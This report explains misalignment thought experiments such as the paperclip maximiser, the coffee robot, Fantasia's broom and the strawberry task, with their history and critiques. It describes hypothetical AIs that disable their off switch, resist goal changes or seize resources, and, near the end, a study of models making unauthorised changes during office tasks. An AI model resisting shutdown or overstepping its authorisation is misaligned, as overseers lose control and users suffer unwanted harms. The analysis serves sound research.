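# The paperclip maximiser and other thought experiments about misaligned AI goals

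## What are these thought experiments, and what is a misaligned goal?

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine, far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom described such a machine turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The machine isn't hostile to people. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal, since a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

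The coffee robot has a more modest goal. Someone sends it out for coffee, and it works out that it will fail if anybody switches it off along the way, so it disables its own off switch, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a TED talk, Stuart Russell (2017) added that the robot would probably also taser the other customers in Starbucks who might interfere.

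Both are thought experiments, imagined cases that people use to support or test a general claim. The claim here is that a machine can do great harm by competently pursuing a goal that differs from what people want. Bostrom is a philosopher, and Russell is a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Their stories use a few terms from AI.

### Agents, objectives and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses between actions in the light of what they will bring about: a person, a chess program, a robot on an errand. An objective, or utility function, is a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. The textbook agent takes whichever action has the highest expected score. To find the expected score of an action, multiply the score of each outcome by the chance that the action leads to it, and add up the results:

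expected score of action *a* = Σ (probability of outcome *o*, given *a*) × (score of *o*)

Suppose a robot's objective awards 10 points for delivering hot coffee and none for delivering it cold. The coffee has a 70% chance of arriving hot if the robot follows the garden path and a 90% chance if it cuts across the flower bed. The expected scores are 7 and 9, so the robot cuts across the flower bed. Its owner may love those flowers, but they don't count towards the score. A change to the world that the objective leaves out, like the ruined flower bed, is called a side effect. If the designer notices and subtracts 1 point for trampled flowers, the short cut still scores higher, by 8 to 7. The robot takes the path only if the penalty is more than 2 points, so the designer has to remember the flowers and also set the penalty about right.

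The coffee robot follows the same rule. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that an agent that maximises expected utility can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no survival instinct.

Designers of learning systems seldom write out an objective line by line. They let the system act, score what it does, and adjust it so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This training score is called the reward. Since no instrument measures what people want, the reward usually rests on a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For example, a social-media company that would like to show people posts they value may count clicks instead. Russell says in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that this proxy has already failed, because the algorithms learned to get more clicks by manipulating people's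 preferences. He gives no figures for the size of the effect, but the logic is the same as in the flower bed example, since the score counts clicks and leaves out the reader's state of mind.

A goal is misaligned when an agent that pursues it well brings about things that the people concerned do not want. A robot that trips and spills the coffee is clumsy rather than misaligned, because more skill would fix the problem, whereas more skill makes a misaligned robot worse.

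"The people concerned" may want different things. Russell imagines a digital assistant whose user has double-booked an anniversary dinner and a meeting with the secretary-general. The assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane, which suits the user's wife but disregards the other passengers. This problem mostly doesn't arise in the classic stories, because they end in outcomes that everyone would hate.

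### Two ways for a goal to go wrong

The flower-bed robot does what its scores favour, but the scores are wrong. Researchers call this a misspecified objective, or outer misalignment, meaning that the stated objective or reward differs from what the designers wanted. Bostrom blames the paperclip catastrophe on a big mistake of this sort, made by a well-meaning team of programmers in designing the machine's goal system.

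Now suppose that the designers get the reward exactly right. They give points only for coffee that the owner enjoys, and they assign the right value to the flowers. But during training, the kitchen happens to have the only red door in the house. One robot might learn to bring coffee, while another might learn to go through the red door and bring back whatever is on the counter. Both earn identical rewards throughout training, so the designers can't tell them apart by their rewards. Then the owner moves to a house where the red door leads to the garage, and the second robot brings back a tin of paint. This robot has a wrongly learned goal, also called inner misalignment, which means that it came out of training with a goal other than the one its designers trained it on.

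The two problems need different fixes. A designer can, at least in principle, fix a misspecified objective by rewriting it. Rewriting the reward would not help the robot with the red door, because its reward was already correct. Its designers would need more varied training, or a way to look inside the system and see what it had learned.

Most of the well-known stories describe the first fault. Somebody states a goal and the machine has it, with no training in between. Another of Russell's examples is a partial exception. A domestic robot must feed hungry children, finds the fridge empty, and cooks the family cat. Russell explains that the robot has not properly learned what people value, so it misses that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. He does not say whether the robot's training left out pets or whether the robot drew the wrong conclusion from good training,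 and only the second would be a wrongly learned goal in the strict sense.

### Three families of story

In a runaway-optimiser story, a very capable machine pursues one trivial goal without limit. The paperclip maximiser is one example. Another comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, who suggested that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build itself more computers.

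In an everyday-task story, a machine does harm while carrying out an ordinary chore. Examples include the coffee robot, the cat-cooking robot and the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron in Disney's *Fantasia*. Nate Soares (2017), who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the broom to introduce the subject in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google. He later said in Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator* that the cartoon illustrates AI going wrong much better than the *Terminator* films do.

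In a wish story, someone gets exactly what they asked for instead of what they meant. King Midas asks for everything he touches to turn to gold, and this includes his food, drink and relatives. Russell calls the general problem of misspecified objectives "the King Midas problem".

| Family | Story | Who and when | Intended point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway optimiser | Paperclip maximiser | Bostrom, 2003 | A superior intellect need not have humanlike goals, and a mistake in its goal could be catastrophic |
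| Runaway optimiser | Riemann hypothesis machine | Minsky, in print by 2003 | A harmless goal can give a reason to seize resources |
| Everyday task | Coffee robot | Russell, 2016–17 | A fixed goal gives a reason to prevent shutdown |
| Everyday task | Broom and cauldron | Disney, 1940; Soares, 2017 | Harm needs no malice |
| Everyday task | Robot that cooks the cat | Russell, 2017 | One such accident would end the home-robot industry, so makers have every incentive to get values right |
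| Wish | King Midas | Greek legend; Russell, 2017 | The purpose we state may not be the one we have |

These families overlap. Bostrom follows the paperclip passage with a warning about getting what we wish for, and the broom does a chore under a spell. Sorting the thought experiments is still useful because an objection to one family may not apply to another. For example, a critic may fairly say that nobody would build a machine to maximise paperclips, but that objection doesn't apply to a robot that fetches coffee, which many companies would like to sell.

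### What an imagined case can establish

It is odd that we can learn about real machines by imagining fictional ones. Philosophers of science face the same puzzle in physics, where Galileo and Einstein got results from experiments they performed only in their heads. John Norton gives the most deflationary answer in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, where he argues that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument presented as a vivid story. He reasons that pure thought can only transform what we already know, so the conclusion deserves belief only to the extent that the underlying argument justifies it.

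Norton's main example is Einstein's spinning disc, which someone measures with short rods. Special relativity shortens a moving rod along its direction of motion. Rods laid along the rim move lengthwise, so they shrink and more of them are needed to go round, while rods pointing out from the centre move sideways and keep their length. The measured circumference is therefore more than π times the diameter, so the disc's geometry is not Euclidean. Norton writes this out as four premises and two conclusions, leaving out only the picture.

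A picture can also mislead. Joseph Petzold wrote to Einstein in 1919 with a rival version, which treats the disc as a set of nested rings. Each ring shrinks along its rim but keeps its radius, so the circumference is *less* than π times the diameter. The two versions are about equally easy to imagine, but they contradict each other, so at least one must contain a false premise or a bad inference. Writing both arguments down is the way to find it.

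Norton limits the thesis to the natural sciences, though he expects it to work elsewhere, and not everyone accepts it even for the sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) lists several complaints, including that a thought experiment loses its force when restated as an argument, and that imagining the case may be how we find the premises in the first place. Another objection is that two people can draw different arguments from the same thought experiment, which makes it hard to see how the thought experiment could itself be an argument. This dispute matters little for stories about AI, because we can grant that imagination supplies the premises and still insist on seeing them before we believe the conclusion. But the objection about different arguments is a useful warning. Bostrom's own paper uses the paperclip machine once to show that artificial minds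 need not have human motives, and again to show the harm a programming mistake might do. Someone could accept the first argument and reject the second.

King Midas makes a convenient trial of the method:

1. Midas wishes that everything he touches will turn to gold.
2. Whoever grants the wish carries out its words exactly and takes account of nothing else.
3. Midas touches his food, his drink and his relatives, and he values them above gold.
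4. He cannot take the wish back.
5. Therefore the wish leaves him worse off.

The argument is sound enough, but it concerns one king. A conclusion about AI requires three further premises: that people who give a machine an objective tend to leave out things they value, that the machine will treat the objective as the wish-granter treats the wish, and that nobody will be able to correct it in time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume something like the first in their model, in which the human cannot simply write down her utility function correctly. The other two are open to dispute. The legend gives no evidence for any of the three, though it makes them easy to accept without noticing.

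Writing out the premises also shows how strong a conclusion each thought experiment is meant to support. Some are meant only to show that something is possible. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls these "necessity refuters" because they refute a claim that something *must* be so. The paperclip maximiser, as it first appears in Bostrom's paper, is one of them. One coherent counterexample, even one with a silly goal, is enough to refute the claim that a brilliant machine would have to have sensible goals. But it doesn't show whether such a machine is likely, or whether the methods engineers actually use could produce one. Russell makes a stronger claim about the coffee robot when he says that its misbehaviour "follows from having a concrete, definite objective". One imagined robot cannot prove this, because the claim covers a whole class of agents.

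Because readers meet the story before any premises, it can act as what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called an "intuition pump", a story that gets its audience to exclaim that of course it must be so. Dennett coined the phrase in 1980 to criticise John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Searle concluded from it that a computer running a program understands nothing either. "They're not arguments, they're stories," Dennett says of intuition pumps in John Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996). Taken literally, this contradicts Norton, but the two are compatible as advice. Norton's method will bring out any good argument a story contains, and if it brings out none, the audience has been responding to the story alone.

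Dennett was fond of making intuition pumps and did not want to abolish them. His remedy, which he credits to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is to "turn all the knobs", which means varying the details of the story to see whether the intuition survives. If changing a detail that ought to be irrelevant changes the verdict, that detail was probably what made the story persuasive. The forum essay *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* reprints the main passages. In the Chinese room, the knobs include the size of the system, its speed and what it is made of. Hofstadter noticed that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" led readers to picture a program far smaller than one that could hold a conversation.

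We can also vary the details of the AI stories to see which ones matter. Russell replaces paperclips with digits of pi, and the argument works just as well. Other details matter a great deal. If Midas could cancel his wish after one bad meal, his story would no longer be a tragedy, so much of it depends on premise 4. Dennett also thought that thought experiments lose value as they depart further from reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is less strict, and points out that physicists learn a good deal by asking what would happen under a different law of gravity. However, physicists can use equations to work out what follows from the change, while storytellers writing about a superintelligent machine mostly have to supply the consequences themselves. This report therefore treats each story below as it treated Midas, first stating the premises in plain words and then varying the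 details.

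## Where did the paperclip maximiser come from, and what was it meant to show?

The paperclip maximiser dates from 2003, but its plot is at least as old as the story of Midas. Ancient writers disagreed about how that story ended. Aristotle mentions in the *Politics* that Midas starved among his gold. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, Midas survives because he can take back his wish. He begs the god Bacchus for help and loses the golden touch by washing in the river Pactolus.

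### Magic servants and a bottle factory

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then forgets the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, but both halves keep carrying water until the sorcerer comes home. Goethe took the plot from Lucian, a second-century Greek satirist.

In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), a wish goes wrong in another way. A man wishes on a magic paw for £200, and soon afterwards a representative of his son's employer arrives to say that machinery has killed the son and that the firm is offering £200 in compensation. The broom causes trouble because the apprentice doesn't know the word that would stop it. The paw stops after granting the wish, but the means are horrible. A holy man enchanted it to teach people not to meddle with fate, which makes it a trap. The broom is a better model for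 a machine because nobody designed it to hurt anyone.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied both tales to computers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He drew on IBM's draughts-playing machines, which adjusted their strategy by studying past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener inferred that people may not understand what a learning machine is doing until it has finished. He compared the machine's owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot feel what position his body is in. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine may have an off switch but not know that it is time to use it.

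Wiener's own examples were more practical than the fairy tales. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum production, the owner may go bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight wars from a war game may win on points even though the country doesn't survive, if the game's rules for victory don't match what its people want. Wiener concluded that when people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

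Unlike the story of Midas, Wiener's account gives a reason to think that people will fail to correct a machine in time: the machine is faster than they are. His bottle factory also closely resembles a paperclip factory, since it makes as much of a trivial product as possible, without malice. But it harms only the owner's finances. It doesn't borrow money, buy up its neighbours or lock the owner out, because it can't do anything except make bottles.

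### Minsky's machine

A more capable machine could do those other things, and Marvin Minsky was among the first to explain why it might. Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* reprints part of Minsky's 1983 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*, in which Minsky warned against "goal-achieving programs" that make themselves more and more powerful. He thought people would be tempted to build such programs, partly to save the effort of working out what they themselves want, and that a small, careless design error could lead the programs to "place their goals ahead of ours".

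The argument about resources came a little later. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalls a conversation from about 1990, when Minsky was chairing his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that an infant takes on the enormous task of learning a language as a step towards getting a drink of water. Similarly, a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn the resources of the universe into computers. A small goal can therefore lead to a very large project.

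In the best-known version, the machine has to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Russell and Peter Norvig included it in the 2003 edition of their textbook, writing only that Minsky "once suggested" it. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, says more cautiously that the idea "possibly originates" with him. Drexler was writing about 25 years after the conversation. Minsky probably told some such story, but the evidence is second-hand.

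By then, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already treated the story as a stock objection in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). In the story, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns the whole solar system into computing material, killing everyone. One possibility he considered was that a friendly AI might do this by failing to think through the consequences. He thought this unlikely, because an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice that people would object. He also expected many smaller mistakes of the same kind to show up in the laboratory first.

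The other possibility was that somebody makes the proof the machine's only goal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". People want a proof for further reasons, which require somebody to be there to read it, and nobody wants one badly enough to kill six billion people. A designer who copies the goal into a machine without those reasons leaves out everything that limits what people would do to achieve it.

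Mathematicians and AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and no AI took over the Earth in the process. This hardly tests Minsky's story, in which the machine has no other goal and its computers are too slow for the task. His example differs from the paperclip maximiser in that a proof can be finished, while making as many paperclips as possible never ends. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that once a machine has achieved a goal that no later event can undo, the goal gives it no further reason to exist.

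### The texts of 2003

The earliest known mention of the paperclips is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed the far future of technology. He was explaining why hostile AIs disturbed him, and said he expected them to have none of the qualities under discussion "except for pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the example or suggest that it was new.

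Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, held from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and put it on his website at about the same time. He wrote that a superintelligence might have as its sole goal "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". Just before this, he had discussed a superintelligence that serves humanity with no desire to rebel, and had found nothing implausible in it. Both examples illustrate that people shouldn't assume an artificial mind will long for freedom or care about anything they would recognise as worthwhile.

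The paper was more hopeful than its reputation suggests. A friendly machine would keep its goal for the same reason the paperclip machine would, and Bostrom offered this mainly as good news, since a machine that starts out friendly can be relied on not to give up its friendliness. He concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

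Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both have a claim to the paperclip idea. Asked about it on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018, Yudkowsky said, "As far as I know, it's me." In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message in which, as he remembered it, he had described an AI that fills space with molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody has publicly produced the message, and searches of the Extropians archive and of SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded in 2000, have found no mention of paperclips before March 2003.

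Yudkowsky's mailing-list post predates the presentation of Bostrom's paper by more than four months. But people write conference papers well before they present them, so Bostrom may have had the example by March. His paper cites Yudkowsky twice on other matters and credits nobody for the paperclips. Earlier versions of the Alignment Forum's reference entry credited first Bostrom and then conversations between the two men. The current version, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, credits Yudkowsky's post.

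Yudkowsky wrote the earliest surviving mention of the paperclip maximiser, and Bostrom was the first to publish an argument around it. They knew each other's work, so it seems more likely that one got the example from the other than that both came up with it independently. No written record shows who thought of it first.

### Who gave the machine its goal?

In the best-known version, somebody tells a machine to make paperclips and it takes the instruction too far. This is closer to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI that manages a factory is given the goal of maximising paperclip production, and neither text from 2003 describes it. In Bostrom's 2003 conference paper, programmers make "a big mistake" in designing the goal system and end up with a paperclip machine, but he never says that they wanted paperclips. The book reached a far larger audience than the paper, and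 the browser game *Universal Paperclips* later let players play as the machine.

Yudkowsky has since objected that people drew the wrong lesson. In 2018 he explained that he had meant a complete failure to control a superintelligence's goals, which leaves it with one that "from our perspective seems randomly-rolled". Suppose the most efficient way to satisfy this goal is to repeat a certain molecular shape as many times as possible in every gram of matter. The shape happens to look like a paperclip, but its purpose is not to hold paper together. As Multicore and colleagues describe this reading, people gave the AI some other goal and its internal processes produced a strange one. They now call the machine a "squiggle maximiser" so that readers don't imagine an office-supplies company.

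| When | Text | What the machine maximises or seeks | How it comes to have that goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Wiener's article | Output of bottles | Somebody programs the factory that way |
| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* | A solution to the Riemann hypothesis | Somebody asks for it, or makes it the only goal |
| March 2003 | Yudkowsky's Extropians message | Paperclips | He doesn't say |
| Summer 2003 | Bostrom's paper | Paperclips | Programmers make a mistake in its goal system |
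| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Paperclips | Somebody gives the goal to a factory's AI |
| 2018 | Yudkowsky's later account | Tiny molecular shapes | It arises in the machine and nobody chooses it |

The design mistake Bostrom describes is a misspecified objective, while in the squiggle reading the machine learns the wrong goal. Yudkowsky's sentence from March 2003 fits either reading because it describes the machine's goal without explaining how the machine acquired it.

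His other writing from the period fits Bostrom's reading better. In 2001 he blamed the Riemann catastrophe on a designer who chose the wrong goal. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, advised anyone who wanted something besides paperclips that they "should not build a paperclip optimization process". That advice would make little sense if nobody had chosen the goal. Still, he may have had both problems in mind, and researchers only began to use the terms "outer" and "inner" alignment in 2019. The missing message could settle the matter, but without it the squiggle reading depends on what Yudkowsky said 15 years later.

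The choice of reading affects which objections work. Many people first object that no sensible company would tell a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclips. That is a fair objection to the factory version, but not to the squiggle version, in which the company may have asked for something sensible. Anyone defending the squiggle version instead has to explain why training would produce such an alien goal.

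Some writers use "paperclip maximiser" both for an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and for any AI whose goal misses what people want, with similar results. A comment in *Paperclip maximizer*, on the reference site Arbital, explains that a prediction that an AI will "become a paperclip maximizer" may mean only the second, and that the AI's goal needn't be anything as easy to understand as paperclips. Specialists find this shorthand convenient, but someone who hears it for the first time will naturally picture the office supplies.

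### The argument in numbered steps

Both readings fit the following argument:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal.
2. People might produce such a machine without meaning to.
3. The machine can make more paperclips if it controls more matter and energy, and if nobody stops it or changes its goal.
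4. Its goal gives no weight to anything else, and no number of paperclips is enough.
5. It is capable enough to take what it needs and to defeat anyone who tries to stop it.
6. Therefore, people might produce, without meaning to, a machine that destroys them for the sake of paperclips.

Bostrom's point about artificial motives depends only on premise 1, while his warning about a programming mistake depends on all five. Premise 3 is a case of instrumental convergence, which comes up again in the coffee robot thought experiment.

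Premise 4 depends on the exact form of the goal. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the machine's utility function as linear in the number of paperclips and in the number of seconds that each one lasts:

score = Σ (seconds that each paperclip lasts), added up over every paperclip that ever exists

A thousand paperclips that last a year score the same as one that lasts a thousand years. "Linear" means that the billionth paperclip is worth as much as the first, so the machine never has enough. It will also accept terrible odds. Suppose it can run an ordinary factory and be sure of making a million paperclips. Or it can try to seize the planet, with one chance in a thousand of making a trillion paperclips and otherwise making none. If all the paperclips last equally long, the factory is worth a million and the attempt is worth a billion on average, so the machine tries to seize the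 planet even though it will almost certainly fail. A goal that levelled off after the first million would favour the factory. Bostrom later imagined a machine with a fixed target of that sort and argued that it would still be dangerous, which the next section discusses.

Multicore and colleagues explain that paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, as they might about winning a war. The argument works just as well with a noble goal such as eliminating cancer, which a machine could achieve completely by instantly vaporising every human being.

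Premise 5 matters much more. A paperclip maximiser with roughly human abilities might get a job and spend its wages on paperclips, and people would think it harmless. The catastrophe requires a machine that people can't control. Bostrom argues that they couldn't control the maximiser because it would plan better than they do and could invent new technologies. He suggests that it could kill, persuade or block its opponents. In the usual story, the machine becomes this capable by repeatedly improving its own intelligence, but the argument doesn't require that. Multicore and colleagues point out that in a heavily automated society, a less intelligent machine might take over the other machines with one fairly narrow trick.

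### Can a brilliant machine have a silly goal?

Premise 1 is the orthogonality thesis. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles and a point can move along one without moving along the other. Bostrom defended the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. He wrote "more or less any" level of intelligence and goal because there are exceptions. For example, a machine whose goal was to become stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

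Bostrom argued in part that people generalise from too few kinds of mind. The minds of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill may seem very different, but their brains were almost identical compared with all the minds that could exist. Engineers could in principle build a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom thought this would be easier than building one with human values, because the goal is much simpler to state.

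Bostrom also used an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational. Bostrom didn't dispute this, but pointed out that the man might be superb at arranging his life so that all his agonies fall on Tuesdays, which would make him highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense of the word.

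Many people still feel that a truly intelligent machine would think about its paperclips and lose interest. They argue, reasonably, that intelligent people drop beliefs that don't survive scrutiny and sometimes drop goals for the same reason. They expect a machine far cleverer than we are to be better at this, and "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't look like a goal that would survive much scrutiny.

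The usual reply is that scrutinising a goal requires a standard to judge it by. Evidence about the world can show that a belief is false, but it doesn't by itself count against a goal. The machine could judge whether to drop its goal only by the number of paperclips that would result, and dropping it would lead to fewer. People can give up a goal because, unlike the machine, they have others. A man who spends every weekend on his stamp collection may notice that he has lost his friends, and sell the stamps because he also wants company.

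I find this reply convincing for the machine in the story, but it assumes that the machine has a single fixed goal. Bostrom accepted this limit in 2003, claiming the reasoning only for a machine with "a clearly identified top goal". He wrote that it need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and may have no top goal at all. A machine with a jumble of half-formed aims might well reflect on them and change. Whether today's AI systems are more like that machine or the paperclip maximiser depends on how they are built and trained, and a later section looks at the evidence.

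Another objection comes from moral internalism, the view in moral philosophy that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motivation not to do it. If that is true, a machine that worked out that killing everyone is wrong would have some motivation not to do it. Yudkowsky once listed the claim that moral internalism is false as part of the orthogonality thesis, alongside the claim that AIs are "not automatically nice", and challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which statements he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, found the other statements too full of jargon to judge, and assumed that all the statements meant roughly the same thing.

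You could accept moral internalism, the view that making a moral judgement brings some motivation to act on it, and still expect some highly intelligent machines to be dangerous. A machine might predict exactly what people call wrong without ever making the moral judgement itself, much as an atheist can learn what a religion forbids without taking it as a reason to act. Even if the machine did make the judgement, the motivation could be far too weak to outweigh its goal of making paperclips. Bostrom made a similar point in 2012, when he argued that a machine could be an excellent planner while lacking some other faculty that full rationality requires.

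Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for catastrophe is invalid because it uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will outgrow human control relies on general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, which includes the ability to think about one's goals. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis fails if "intelligence" is general throughout, and they see no reason to expect a machine that outclasses humanity if it is only instrumental. They accept that instrumental AI could do serious damage through bad design or bad use.

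Bostrom's own papers lend this some support. His 2003 paper defined a superintelligence as vastly better than people at nearly everything, including wisdom and social skill. He also thought it could surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking. His 2012 definition is much narrower and doesn't mention wisdom. Someone who takes premise 1 from the later paper and premise 5 from the earlier one may be doing what Müller and Cannon describe.

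A defender can avoid the problem by using the narrow sense throughout. To defeat people, a machine has to predict what they will do and plan better than they can. It may need to understand ethics very well, as a confidence trickster may understand honesty, but it doesn't need to be guided by it. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) defends the thesis along similar lines, arguing that a superintelligence could be good at moral reasoning and still have bad goals. On this view, the ability to think about one's goals is another skill the machine can use to make paperclips.

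This keeps the argument valid, but the defender now has to show that planning skill alone could let a machine overcome all human resistance. Müller and Cannon doubt that a mind could be so flexible about everything else and so rigid about its purpose. The thesis claims only that such a mind is possible, and nobody has shown that it isn't.

For the same reason, the orthogonality thesis predicts very little. It would be true even if every AI ever built turned out to be kind. A critic can accept the thesis as a claim about all possible minds and still doubt that engineers could produce a paperclip maximiser, since a system that learns enough about the world to be dangerous might also pick up much of what people care about. This is an objection to premise 2, and answering it requires evidence about real systems and how they are trained.

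## How can a machine do great harm while doing a chore?

Carrying water, tidying an office and cooking dinner are small jobs that can be finished, unlike the paperclip maximiser's. If a machine does great harm while doing one of them, the harm must come from something other than a boundless goal.

### The broom that is never quite sure

Soares asked the audience at Google to imagine that Mickey Mouse enchants the broom by writing a program. The program gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and the broom looks for actions with a high expected score. Because the score can never exceed 1, the broom lacks the obvious reason to overfill the cauldron that it would have if it earned a point for every bucket.

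The trouble is that the broom can't be certain that the cauldron is full. Soares suggests that it might have a leak, or that "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Since a full cauldron scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the expected score is simply the probability that the cauldron is full, and anything that raises the probability raises the score. Suppose that ten buckets make the broom 90% confident, and that each further bucket removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt:

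| Buckets poured | Confidence that the cauldron is full | Gain from the last bucket | Expected score if each bucket costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | | 0.890 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.979 |
| 12 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.987 |
| 13 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9869 |

A small penalty for effort is enough to make the broom stop. Without one, it never stops, because every bucket adds something to its expected score. If Mickey subtracts 0.001 for each bucket, the broom still pours the twelfth, which adds 0.009. The thirteenth would add only 0.0009, less than the penalty, so the broom stops at a confidence of 0.999.

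However, the penalty applies only to buckets. Suppose the broom could also break open a water pipe, which would flood the workshop, use no buckets and make the broom 99.9% confident of success. This plan has an expected score of 0.999, and the best plan with buckets scores 0.987, so the broom breaks the pipe. The flood doesn't lower its score because Mickey set no penalty for flooding. The penalty for buckets has made breaking the pipe more attractive.

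In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied the same reasoning to a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. The machine may have miscounted, or some paperclips may not meet the specification. A sensible machine never puts the chance of failure at zero, so it always has some reason to count again, build better instruments and gather resources for more checking. Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine has no reason to carry on once its goal is finished, but this helps only if the machine is certain that it has succeeded.

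A finite goal is still safer than an endless one. The paperclip maximiser risks trying to seize the planet because it could gain so much, but a broom that is already 99.9% confident the cauldron is full has almost nothing to gain. Suppose that taking over the castle would raise its confidence to 99.999%, but that if the attempt failed, angry people would empty the cauldron. The broom should try only if the chance of failure is below about one in a thousand. A finite goal therefore makes a weak machine cautious, and the extreme version of the story needs a machine so capable that it can take drastic measures with little effort and almost no risk.

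### The vase and the cat

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and the robot earns reward only for moving the box, so it probably knocks the vase over. Unlike the broom, this robot does its task once and stops. The fault is entirely in what the objective leaves out, as it was with the flower bed.

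The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every such hazard. They also argued that side effects should be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better.

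Russell's robot cooks the cat as an ingredient, whereas the vase was only in the way. The robot may know that the cat will be dead afterwards, but it can't weigh the value of a pet against the value of a dinner. A general rule against irreversible changes wouldn't help, because cooking a chicken is also irreversible.

### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky's version of the chore is to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, on a plate. He explained it in the 2018 interview with Sam Harris, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*. The task raises no deep moral question, yet he thinks at least 90% of the work of making AI safe is getting a machine to do it "without destroying the whole damned universe".

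He suggests that the machine might build other superintelligent machines to help it, prevent people from shutting it down, or put giant fortresses around the strawberries to make success as close to certain as possible. The fortresses serve the same purpose as the broom's extra buckets, but the strawberry task also gives people a reason to build such a capable machine. A broom that can only carry water can at worst flood a workshop. Copying a strawberry cell by cell requires biotechnology that nobody has invented, so a machine that can do it can also do many other things that its designers haven't thought of and can't penalise.

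Some versions of the task add that the machine must then do nothing else, which may make the test harder than necessary. A machine that cared about people would find it difficult to put down the strawberries and do nothing while nearly two people die every second, so failing this version wouldn't show that a machine was dangerous. The story also leaves out the option of asking for the biotechnology in stages and inspecting each one.

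### Side effects in real office work

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI systems make changes the user didn't authorise, the equivalent of breaking a vase while doing a chore. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It compared every change a model made with a list of the changes the user had authorised. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and a model oversteps if it also comments on the company's internal ticket.

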